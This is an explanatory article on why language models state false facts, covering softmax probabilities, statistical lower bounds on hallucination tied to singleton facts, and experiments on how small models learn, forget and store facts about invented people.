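# Why language models invent facts, and whether stored knowledge can be separated from general capability

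## What do "hallucination" and "stored knowledge" mean in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and estimates what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to hold conversations. They answer many factual questions correctly, but they sometimes give a false answer in the same fluent, assured style, which researchers call hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong titles for the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, a co-author of the company's research on the subject, and three wrong dates for his birthday.

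### From a sentence to a probability

Take an invented person and an invented fact: "Ilse Marran was born in Trieste." A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A rare name may take several tokens, but for simplicity let each city here be one. Given "Ilse Marran was born in", the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

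pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

where uᵢ is the score of token i. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work this through for a vocabulary of four words with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of 44, 33, 15 and 8 percent. Put Trieste, Vienna, Prague and Oslo in place of their words, and the model favours Trieste, though not by much. If the software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, it will print a wrong city more than half the time. It can also sharpen the odds by dividing all the scores by a number below one, called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1 the top word gets 95 percent. That helps only if the top word is the right one; had Vienna scored highest, Vienna would get the 95 percent.

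The probabilities always sum to one, however low the scores, so the model always produces some token. Abstention, such as replying "I don't know", is also a string of tokens, and the model produces it only if training has made those tokens likely at that point. Calibration is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a calibrated model assigns a 44 percent probability to each of a thousand answers, about 440 of them will be right.

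The scores depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them. In training, the model receives real text, and at each position the training program computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For Trieste at 44 percent, the loss is about 0.8. At 8 percent, it would be about 2.5. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, a method called gradient descent, and repeats the process with more text. Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself shows which token came next. The loss doesn't measure truth, so a web page with the wrong birthplace affects the weights in the same way as a page with the right one.

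This first and largest stage is called pretraining, and it often runs over trillions of tokens (*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026). Post-training is everything afterwards that turns the model into an assistant. In the usual sequence, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses that people have marked as better and worse. The first step is a form of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Recent models add more reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the well-scored ones more likely. The open model in *Olmo 3* (2025) uses reinforcement learning as its third post-training stage, with roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following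 and chat. Some developers also insert a "mid-training" stage on selected data, so the line between pretraining and the later stages is less sharp than the names suggest.

### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The transformer chapter of the same textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025 draft) describes a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. Each token passes through the stack as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Every block computes something from the vector and adds the result back in.

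The model has to predict the birthplace at the position of the word "in". Before the first layer, the vector there represents only that word and its place in the sentence. An attention layer compares the current position with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds up their contents according to those weights, so information about "Ilse Marran" and "born" can reach the last position. Attention is the only part of the block that moves information between tokens. The feed-forward layer that follows works on one position at a time, so it can use the name only if attention has already brought that information to the last position.

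A normalisation layer comes before each of these two layers and again just before the final scores. In the common form called RMS normalisation, it divides the vector by its length and multiplies by a constant, which fixes the size and keeps the direction. Because the size is fixed, when one part of the vector grows, the rest must shrink, and this affects old facts when a model learns new ones.

A feed-forward layer has a simple formula. Leaving out some constants, it is

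output = Σᵢ φ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the incoming vector, kᵢ and vᵢ are vectors of trained weights, x · kᵢ measures how well x matches kᵢ, and φ is a simple function that typically cuts off negative values. Each kᵢ can then pass for a key and each vᵢ for the value it unlocks. Geva and colleagues put forward this reading in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). They conjectured that a key responds to some pattern in the text and that its value favours the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. Later work treats the idea with some care; *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls it one interpretation of the layer.

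Experimental evidence indicates that new facts go most readily into the feed-forward layers of an ordinary model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model of 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 facts that it could already produce and 8,000 that it could not. The model learned 1 percent of the new facts when only the attention weights could change. It learned 94 percent when only the feed-forward weights could change, almost exactly as many as when all weights could change. But facts can also be stored elsewhere. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer that had attention layers but no feed-forward layers, and it still learned the facts in a large set of invented biographies.

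### A memory with three facts

Researchers who want to know how storage itself behaves often strip the network down to an associative memory, in which a key (the subject) retrieves a value (the answer). The classical version, which Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, take as their starting point, keeps everything in one matrix. For each fact it adds the product of the value vector and the key vector:

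S = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ

To recall fact 1, we multiply S by k₁. If every key has length one, the result is the right answer, v₁, plus each of the other values multiplied by the overlap between its key and k₁. Zhong and colleagues call v₁ the signal and the rest noise, which is zero if the keys do not overlap.

In practice they do overlap. Palit and colleagues take the key of a fact to be the person's name together with the attribute in question, and texts ask about birthplaces in much the same words whoever the person is. They therefore write each key as

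kᵢ = √α μ + √(1−α) eᵢ

where μ is a part that all the keys share, eᵢ belongs to one fact alone, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much is shared. If the individual parts are at right angles to μ and to one another, any two different keys overlap by exactly α.

Now store three facts: Ilse Marran was born in Trieste, Tomas Reyl in Oslo, Nadia Korr in Oslo. Then query the memory for Marran, and also for Pavel Dorn, about whom it holds nothing. The two cities get these scores:

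| Query | City | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilse Marran | Trieste | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ilse Marran | Oslo | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Pavel Dorn | Trieste | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Pavel Dorn | Oslo | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

When there is little overlap, the memory returns Marran's birthplace correctly. At α = 0.6, the two Oslo facts together outweigh hers and the memory returns Oslo, although her fact is still in the matrix unchanged. For Dorn, on whom there is no data, the memory returns Oslo at any α above zero. At α = 0.6, a softmax over the two cities would give Oslo 65 percent for him, a fairly confident answer that reflects what is common among the other people in the memory.

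A trained network is less crude than this. Gradient descent corrects errors on the training data, so it would tend to reduce the mistake about Marran, but it has nothing to correct about Dorn until he appears in the data. Palit and colleagues use a trained version with two layers of weights, a normalisation step between them and a softmax at the end. Crowding is still a problem. For random keys in the one-matrix memory, Zhong and colleagues calculate that noise relative to signal grows in proportion to the number of facts divided by the length of the key vectors. This is one way to approach the question of how many bits of fact a weight can hold.

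### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to its source (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025, *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*). Summarisation researchers then used it for any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. It came to include false claims about the world, with or without a source document, only as models became more capable.

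Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on whether the older or the newer use of the word applies. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is then asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies open questions might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose defining, for every test, what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. A summary of an earnings report would be checked against the report, and an answer about who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature against the prize records. A model that answers "Haruki Murakami" to that question has hallucinated,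 even though no text it was given named the real winner, Jon Fosse.

Some researchers don't count every false claim as a hallucination. In *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use the word only for output that is inconsistent with the prompt or the training data, and treat factual error separately. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 says the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. That is false after the Paris games of 2024, but it is consistent with the training data, so they would not call it a hallucination, as they would a description of a Hong Kong bookshop that never existed. They make the distinction because a model can avoid inventing facts by abstaining when uncertain, without gaining any knowledge, while correcting outdated answers requires new information.

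However, outsiders can seldom search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues build test questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it, so their measurement looks much like a test of factual accuracy. The plainer definition therefore seems better to use. From here on, *hallucination* means a false statement about the world that a model presents as fact. This includes the Tokyo answer, though it is the least puzzling kind because the model repeated what was in its training data.

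In studies of fine-tuning, "hallucination" has a narrower meaning. Kaplan and colleagues use it for a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Suppose a model correctly answered "Trieste" to a question about Ilse Marran, then answers "Oslo" after being trained on facts about other people. They would count that as a hallucination, but not a wrong answer to a question the model has always got wrong. Their percentages therefore measure the loss of previously correct answers and aren't comparable to a chatbot's error rate on a general quiz.

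### Stored knowledge and general capability

*Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes parametric memory, which is stored in the model's weights, from contextual memory, which the model builds from the current prompt and conversation, and from external memory, such as a document store that software searches for the model. Parametric knowledge therefore means the facts a model can produce from its trained weights alone. Closed-book questions test this knowledge because they come with no text to consult, whereas open-book questions supply the relevant text.

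A model may fail the closed-book question about Ilse Marran but answer it easily when her biography is in the prompt. In the second case it draws on general capability, meaning skills that carry over between subjects, such as following rules, drawing inferences and using a text it has been given. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge, the facts or relations that a model reproduces consistently and that someone can verify, from ability, the procedures it applies to a task.

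Stored knowledge is harder to distinguish from general capability in a question like "Was Ilse Marran born by the sea?" Answering it requires knowing her birthplace, knowing that Trieste is a port, and making a small inference from the two. Her biography may give her birthplace without mentioning the port, so even a model that has the biography in front of it relies on knowledge in its weights. Pretraining doesn't separate facts from skills either. Jurafsky and Martin point out that by predicting the last word of ordinary sentences, a model can learn that peonies are flowers, that the square root of 4 is 2, and that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. The model learns vocabulary, arithmetic and literary history through the same loss, and gradient descent stores them in the same set of weights.

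The remaining questions are why a model invents facts when most of the text it learned from was presumably true, and whether its stored facts can be separated from its general capability. If they can, developers could keep the facts in a separate store that they can inspect and correct, and use the network for reasoning. Otherwise, removing facts from the weights would also remove some of the model's ability to reason.

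## Why would a model trained on true text still invent facts?

A model would invent facts even if all its training text were true. The text leaves out most facts of the kinds it contains, but pretraining pushes the model to make statements of those kinds about as often as people write them, whether or not it has learned the details. Two theorems put a lower limit on how often these statements are false.

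### A floor set by rare facts

A model can predict text well and still generate false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) starts with the example of a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a model that predicts text well has to assign them some probability. But if the model generates one by combining a person, a food, a place and a day, the sentence will almost certainly be false.

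The calculation assumes a simplified setting in which each training document states at most one fact, every fact in the corpus is true, and the model generates statements without a prompt. The facts are also arbitrary, meaning that nobody could work out an unseen one from the others. The key quantity is the missing mass, which is the probability that the next document from the same source states a fact the corpus does not contain.

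Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing comes close. Take one document out of the corpus at random and look for its fact in the rest. The search fails exactly when the fact is a singleton, a fact that appears only once. The share of documents that carry singletons therefore estimates how often a fresh document would bring something new. Kalai and Vempala call singletons "monofacts", and their bound is

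g(H) ≥ M − Mis(g, p) − 3e^(−s)/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ)/n)

Here g is the model's probability distribution over statements and H is the set of false ones, so g(H) is the hallucination rate. M is the number of singletons divided by n, the number of training documents. The distribution p gives the frequency of each statement in the source of the text, and Mis(g, p) measures miscalibration on a scale from 0 to 1. The number s is defined so that true statements are at most e^(−s) times as numerous as false ones. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − γ. With a million documents and γ at 1 percent, the last term is about 0.006. The term before it is negligible if falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, so the bound is then approximately the singleton share minus miscalibration.

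Here, a model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives the same probability appear in the source text with that frequency on average. For example, all the statements it gives a probability of one in a million should each make up, on average, one in a million of the statements in the source.

The bound holds because the corpus offers no way to distinguish unseen true statements from unseen false ones. In the source, the unseen true statements have a total probability equal to the missing mass. A calibrated model has to give each of its groups the right total, so it cannot leave this probability out. It spreads the probability evenly over groups that contain both true and false statements, and since nearly all the members are false, false statements receive nearly all of it.

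### Generating is harder than judging

The later theorem covers all kinds of errors and allows for prompts and abstention. OpenAI released it in September 2025, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a version in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They compare writing a valid statement with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

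Suppose the plausible statements divide into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Half the items in the yes-or-no test are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half come from E, each error being equally likely. Any language model can take this test. Count its answer as "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as "invalid" otherwise. Then

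err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the probability that the model generates an error and err_iiv is its failure rate on the "is it valid?" test. |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a calibration gap: take all the statements that the model puts above the threshold, and compare the total probability it gives them with their total share of the training text.

The proof considers the two ways of failing the test separately. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but if the model accepts one, it generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. For true statements that the model rejects, the proof uses calibration. Suppose the statements below the threshold make up 30 percent of the training text. The model then also puts about 30 percent of its own probability below the threshold, within δ. Each valid statement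 there can account for at most 1/|E| of it, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|, and the rest goes to errors. True statements make up only half the test, which explains the factor of two.

If a model has no information about a birthday, it can only guess on the test, so err_iiv is one half. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". With δ at zero, the floor on the error rate is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5 percent. This is close to the error rate of a model that picks one of 365 dates at random, which is wrong 99.7 percent of the time. For spelling, the floor falls to zero because a model can learn the pattern and pass the test.

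### Ten million birthdays

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues turn the inequality into a floor that depends on singletons. With at least 99 percent probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, sr (the singleton rate) is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by N, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, m is 364.

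A corpus of ten million true statements about birthdays might mention two million people once each, perhaps in an obituary, and 80,000 better-known people a hundred times each. The single mentions make up 20 percent of the statements, which is the singleton rate, although 96 percent of the people are singletons. The theorem subtracts 0.5 percentage points for the number of wrong answers and 4.2 for the sample size, so a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 15 percent of the time. With a billion statements in the same proportions, that minimum rises to 19 percent. With only 100,000, the sample-size correction alone exceeds 20 points, so the theorem gives no minimum.

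This error rate is an average that weights each question by how often it appears in the training text, so most of the questions counted are about the 80,000 famous people. The same model would do much worse on names taken at random from a telephone directory.

A model can come close to the floor without making any errors about the two million people who appear once. Kalai and colleagues construct one that memorises every birthday in the corpus, including those that appear only once, and picks a date at random for everyone else. It is calibrated, and in this example its error rate is at most 20.4 percent. All its errors concern people who never appear in the corpus, like Pavel Dorn in the three-fact memory. The theorem uses the two million only to estimate how many such people there are. Real networks often fail to retain a fact that appears once, which adds errors on top of the floor.

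### Where the probability goes

Suppose a pretrained model is given the words "Pavel Dorn's birthday is", and nothing in its weights favours one date over another. The softmax then gives each date a probability of 1/365. This happens even if all the scores are low, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting ten from every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. The software then samples a date, and the resulting sentence reads the same way as one that gives Einstein's actual birthday.

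If such sentences always end with a date in the training text, training discourages the model from predicting "unknown". Moving half its probability from the dates to "unknown" would raise its loss on the next true birthday from 5.9 to 6.6, and gradient descent would move the probability back. Kalai and Vempala similarly remark that a sentence is unlikely to break off with "never mind, I have no idea" when the training data have no such retractions.

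Adding "I don't know" replies to the training text has limited benefit, because they reflect what the writers did not know, which has little to do with what the model has failed to learn. Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that gives this reply to each question as often as it appears in the source of the training text. If one in ten replies to questions about Dorn's birthday is "I don't know", the model abstains a tenth of the time and makes up a date the rest of the time.

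The softmax is only partly to blame. Anything that outputs a probability distribution must divide all of its probability among the possible outputs, and neither proof refers to the network's architecture. The exponential in the softmax gives every false continuation a probability above zero, but that probability can be so small that hallucinations would be rare. The training text and the loss contribute more to hallucination. Post-training can change where the probability goes, although Kalai and colleagues argue that tests which give no credit for "I don't know" work against this.

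### Changing the share of singletons on purpose

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in models small enough to control completely. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the item before it and contain no neural network. The data were film records with six fields: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Miao and Kearns copied each record a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, so that a few records had a great many copies and most had few. They then sampled 10,000 records for training. They varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100 percent by changing the shape of the distribution. Each model generated 10,000 records, and any record that was not among the true ones counted as a hallucination.

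As the singleton rate rose, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0 to about 50 percent. It did not reach 100 percent because miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration. Miao and Kearns didn't treat the bound as an exact formula because the coefficients varied with the type and size of model and with the data.

A bigram model can also attach the wrong genre to a film when every record was in its training data, because once it has printed the director it no longer has access to the film. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the relationship better than it supports the mechanism. The relationship also depended on how the repetition was arranged. When the number of copies followed a bell curve, singleton rates stayed between about 70 and 90 percent and the correlation was much weaker. An early version of the study gave Google's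 Gemini more than a thousand invented statements in its prompt and had it generate more. Gemini's hallucination rate rose with the singleton rate when repetition followed a Pareto distribution, but showed no relationship to it under the bell curve.

Miao and Kearns got a more surprising result when they deliberately miscalibrated a trained bigram model by counting some of the training records twice and rescaling the probabilities. This added no facts and left the singleton rate unchanged. In the early version, with 5,000 training records, double-counting the first 312 raised miscalibration sharply, and hallucination fell by as much as half during the experiment. When they double-counted all 5,000, both measures returned to their starting values, because doubling every count leaves the proportions unchanged.

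They then fine-tuned two small transformers, T5 and GPT-2, on biographical text. Repeating as little as 5 percent of the examples cut hallucination by up to 40 percent, with the largest drop in T5-Small, while accuracy held steady. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations, but repetition late in GPT-2's training raised the hallucination rate.

This agrees with the theory, in which miscalibration is the only term that a developer can change without changing the data, but the practical value is less clear. Repetition concentrates the model's probability on statements it has learned well, so more of what it produces is true when it generates freely. This doesn't help someone who asks about Pavel Dorn, because no well-learned statement answers the question. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model might bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong. The journal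 lists the paper's reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala, so a replication by people further from the theory would be useful.

### Where the floor stops applying

Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala say that hallucination is not inevitable, and OpenAI gives a simple example. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. It would predict ordinary text very badly, so δ would be large and the inequality would not require it to make errors.

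The floor therefore applies to base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, because pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gives too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down slightly would lower the loss, so gradient descent will tend to make that adjustment if the network can. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 are consistent with this: the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and reinforcement learning made it less so. This is only indirect support, because choosing between four letters is a different task from writing a biography. A small δ is also a weak requirement, since δ compares totals at a single threshold, and a model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would have a δ of zero.

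A system that can look up Dorn's birth record no longer depends on what its weights contain. Kalai and Vempala recommend consulting a database of facts even if it contains nothing beyond the training data. But if no record exists, the system still has to abstain or guess.

The other large assumption is that the facts have no pattern. A model can learn the rule behind 17 < 252,395 and apply it to numbers it has never seen, so there is no statistical reason for it to fail. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives a contrasting example, that *The Shining* came out in 1977, which no rule predicts. Many facts fall between these extremes. A surname is some guide to a birthplace, and if most people ate the same lunch in the same place every day, a model could learn their habits. Kalai and Vempala allow for this by multiplying one of the subtracted terms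 by a factor r, which grows as some unseen statements become much more likely than average. With enough pattern in the world, r becomes so large that the bound is uninformative.

Kalai and Vempala doubt that a larger corpus would be enough, even though every additional document adds some facts that were missing. In the heavy-tailed distributions common in language, the share of items that appear exactly once often stays constant however much data one collects, and developers also deliberately remove duplicates from their corpora.

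In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They define innovation as giving any probability to statements outside the training data. Under two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, that truths are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, they prove that a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates. If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of them are false, and if it concentrates on a few, it has no basis for picking the true ones. The hallucination rate is then close to the innovation rate, however large the corpus. Miscalibration helps only to the extent that it stops the model from producing anything new, which is also how OpenAI's question-and-answer program avoids inventing facts.

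This conclusion is stronger than the original, and it depends more on the assumption that unseen statements are indistinguishable. A model that correctly adds two numbers it has never seen together is innovating in this sense without inventing anything. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that their framework doesn't define truth by meaning. It counts a statement as a fact if the source of the text could have produced it. They tried relaxing this definition by training models that used only a few preceding words on 2,350 customer reviews, then asking human and AI judges whether each output could be a review. The share judged not to be reviews closely followed the share of new text. But passing for a review is a much weaker requirement than being true, and they leave open whether the pattern holds for modern language models.

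The floor also doesn't explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. A published article usually appears in many places, such as its author's web page, bibliographies and library indexes, so few references should be singletons. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to poor models, which fit the facts badly even when the data are sufficient. An extreme case is the trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model has to continue them in the same way. If it must choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time, whatever it trains on. A transformer can use the whole sentence, but it has to fit article titles into the same weights as everything else it learns. Kalai and Vempala suggest that this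 limited capacity may be why it garbles titles that appear many times in its training data.

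## How does a model learn a fact, and when does it begin to guess?

The lower bound on errors applies to a finished model, however it was trained. To study how a model learns facts, researchers need to know exactly what text it was trained on and how many times, which is almost impossible with text from the web. Instead, they train small models on biographies of invented people.

### Sixty-four thousand invented people

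Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a transformer with 44 million weights on biographies of 64,000 fictional people. Each person had a unique name and six random attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current city. A program wrote each biography by picking one sentence template per attribute, filling in the details and shuffling the sentences. For each person, the researchers used 20 templates per attribute in training and kept five for testing, so a model that had only memorised sentences would fail the test. Training ran for 16,000 steps of 128 biographies, or about 32 biographies per person.

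Zucchet and colleagues measure knowledge by the loss on the attribute values alone. A model that has learned that "was born in" precedes one of 800 cities, but has learned nothing about individuals, can do no better than give each city a probability of 1/800, for a loss of 6.7. The average over all six attributes is about 6.8. They call this the no-knowledge baseline, because a model can beat it only if it has learned something about particular people.

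The loss falls to the baseline almost at once, then stays there, sometimes for a large part of training, before falling again as the model links names to attributes. This plateau lengthens nearly in proportion to the number of people, which suggests that the model has to see the same person several times before it can learn that a birthplace goes with a name. The same three phases appeared with other learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes, and even in a recurrent network, which reads tokens one after another and has no attention layers.

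### What happens during the plateau

Although the loss hardly moves, the attention layers are changing. When the model gives Trieste too little probability, gradient descent sends the correction back along the connections that produced the prediction. Early in training, the model predicts the city by attending mainly to words such as "was born in", which help it predict a city but not which one. Most of the correction therefore goes to the positions of words that thousands of biographies share. Once the model attends mainly to the name, the correction reaches the feed-forward layers at the name's position, where the model can store the fact.

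To test this, Zucchet and colleagues saved a model at various points in training, then trained a new model from scratch and made it use the attention patterns of a saved one. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 worked worse than those of an untrained network, presumably because they concentrated on the wrong words. The experiment is good evidence that attention determines how quickly the model learns. The evidence that attention to the name is what matters is weaker, because it comes from observing that attention to the name rises during the plateau.

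The plateau gets shorter if some people appear much more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues made the frequency of the person ranked i proportional to i^(−α), so that everyone appears equally often when α = 0. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the size of the population. At α = 0.7, the most common of the 64,000 people would appear about 23,000 times in the run and the rarest about 10 times, instead of 32 times each. The network learns attention patterns from the most common people and can use the same patterns for everyone else. But a skewed distribution slows the next phase, because the rarest people appear less often and facts about them make up most of what remains to be learned.

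A schedule that trains first on a subset of people and then on everyone can get both benefits. Zucchet and colleagues tried this with 128,000 people, and the model ended with 95 percent of attributes correct. Leaving some people out altogether did worse. A model trained on only 83,000 people got 98 percent of their attributes right, which is 63 percent of the attributes for the full population. They ran most of these experiments only once per setting, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

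### Confidence comes with knowledge

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. Shortly after the plateau, when the model begins to learn facts about individuals, its loss on these unseen people rises above the no-knowledge baseline. A loss that high means the model assigns high probability to wrong answers. If it assigns 90 percent probability to one wrong city and divides the rest evenly among the other 799, its loss is 9.0, compared with 6.7 if it treats all 800 cities as equally likely.

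In a sense, the model was guessing all along, since during the plateau it names one of 800 cities at random for any person. At that stage, however, its probabilities accurately reflect its lack of knowledge, so software could use them to detect that the answer was worthless. Once the model has learned facts about individuals, its probabilities are a weaker signal of guessing, though it is still less confident about people who weren't in its training data than about those who were.

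The same learning produces both because the model has learned a procedure that runs on any name. It turns the name into a vector and uses the vector to look up an attribute. In this data set the first names come from a list of 900 and the surnames from a list of 1,000, so a typical stranger shares a first name with about 70 known people and a surname with about 60 others. The stranger's vector will therefore resemble some of the stored keys and bring up parts of their values, much as the three-fact memory returned Oslo for Pavel Dorn. Training corrects the answers only for names in the data.

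This account fits the results, but Zucchet and colleagues did not establish it in detail. They leave open which known people influence the answer for a given stranger. They suggest that storing more people in the same network would crowd the keys and make strangers harder to recognise, but they did not test this. A model also has to unlearn its misplaced confidence before it can learn about new people during fine-tuning.

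### Facts fade between exposures

In real pretraining, billions of tokens may separate two mentions of a rare fact. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured what happens between mentions. They continued pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, on its usual data with 120 invented passages added, including one about a government of Mars. A third of the passages appeared ten times word for word, 100 steps apart. Another third appeared ten times in different paraphrases, and the rest appeared once.

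After each exposure to a passage, the probability the model assigned to its key phrases jumped, then fell until the next exposure. A model learns a fact when these jumps add up faster than they fade, and the fading slows with time. In a version of OLMo that had already been trained on 500 billion tokens, each tenfold increase in the number of steps since the last peak erased about a quarter of the total gain for passages repeated word for word, and about a fifth for paraphrased ones. Verbatim repetition gave larger jumps but faster forgetting, so the two methods ended with nearly equal gains. This may be one reason removing duplicates from a corpus helps.

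The jumps were larger in the model with 7 billion weights than in the one with 1 billion, but they did not grow as pretraining went on. A model trained on more text apparently learns a new fact no faster. Chang and colleagues suggest that a larger corpus helps mainly because it repeats more facts often enough for the model to learn them.

Chang and colleagues calculate from the rate of forgetting that the 7-billion-parameter model, once trained on 500 billion tokens, would lose all the probability gained from a repeated passage after about 105 billion more. If a fact appears less often than that, its probability cannot build up, however long training lasts. In a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens, the fact would have to appear about 14 times, evenly spaced. These figures are rough because the researchers tracked forgetting for only 1,500 steps, or about 6 billion tokens, and extrapolated from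 there.

By the same calculation, a model trained with batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048 would lose the fact completely after 2.8 billion tokens, about 37 times sooner. Much of the difference arises because the smaller batches mean sixteen times as many updates for the same amount of text, and each update can disturb what is stored. Measured in updates, the fact lasts a little under half as long.

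*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports that elapsed time is only one of the things that matter. It studies passages that the Pythia models, another open family, can recite, meaning that a model given the first 32 tokens produces the next 32 exactly. Some of these passages occur more than five times in the training data, and the rest occur five times or fewer. At many points in training, Eichin and colleagues computed how an ordinary batch of text would change the weights, and whether that change would help or harm the model's prediction of each passage.

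From about step 256, the rest of the training data pulled the weights away from memorising the often-repeated passages, and this pull grew stronger until the end of training. These passages needed repetition because other text kept overwriting them. Other text had close to zero average effect on the rare passages, so a few exposures could be enough to memorise them. Memorisation began within the first 1 percent of training, when the loss on both kinds of passage separated from the loss on comparable passages that the model did not memorise.

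This result doesn't show that models generally retain rare facts, because Eichin and colleagues chose rare passages that the final model could recite. They also examined only 32 passages of each kind, and reciting a passage is not the same as knowing a fact. But the result helps explain why a model can retain one fact and not another with equally few mentions.

In experiments that control the number of exposures, a handful is rarely enough for a model to learn a fact, whereas the theoretical model remembers every birthday after one mention. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, inserted the biographies of 20,000 invented people into a billion tokens of web text and varied the number of appearances from 1 to 256. The model rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20 to 80 percent between roughly 10 and 100 exposures. In *Why Pretraining Fails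 to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million weights improved quickly over the first 300 exposures to an invented fact and levelled off at around 1,000.

A developer who watches only the overall loss may not notice that a model is learning rare facts more slowly. Lu and Zhang trained the same network with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and with a 4-bit format. On web text the losses differed by 2 percent, but the 4-bit model needed about one and a half times as many exposures to a fact to reach the same recall. Rare facts make up so few of the tokens that learning them more slowly barely changes the average loss.

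### How many facts fit in the weights?

Even with unlimited repetition, a finite network can store only a limited amount of information, usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Picking one city out of 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models with 1 million to 500 million weights on the attributes of up to 20 million invented people. Because the attributes were random, they could calculate how many bits it takes to write them all down. They then added up the model's loss on the tokens that carry facts, which gives the number of bits the model is still missing. Subtracting this from the total gives the number of bits the model must have stored. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models held about 2 bits per weight, and none held more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, the figure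 was about 1 bit per weight.

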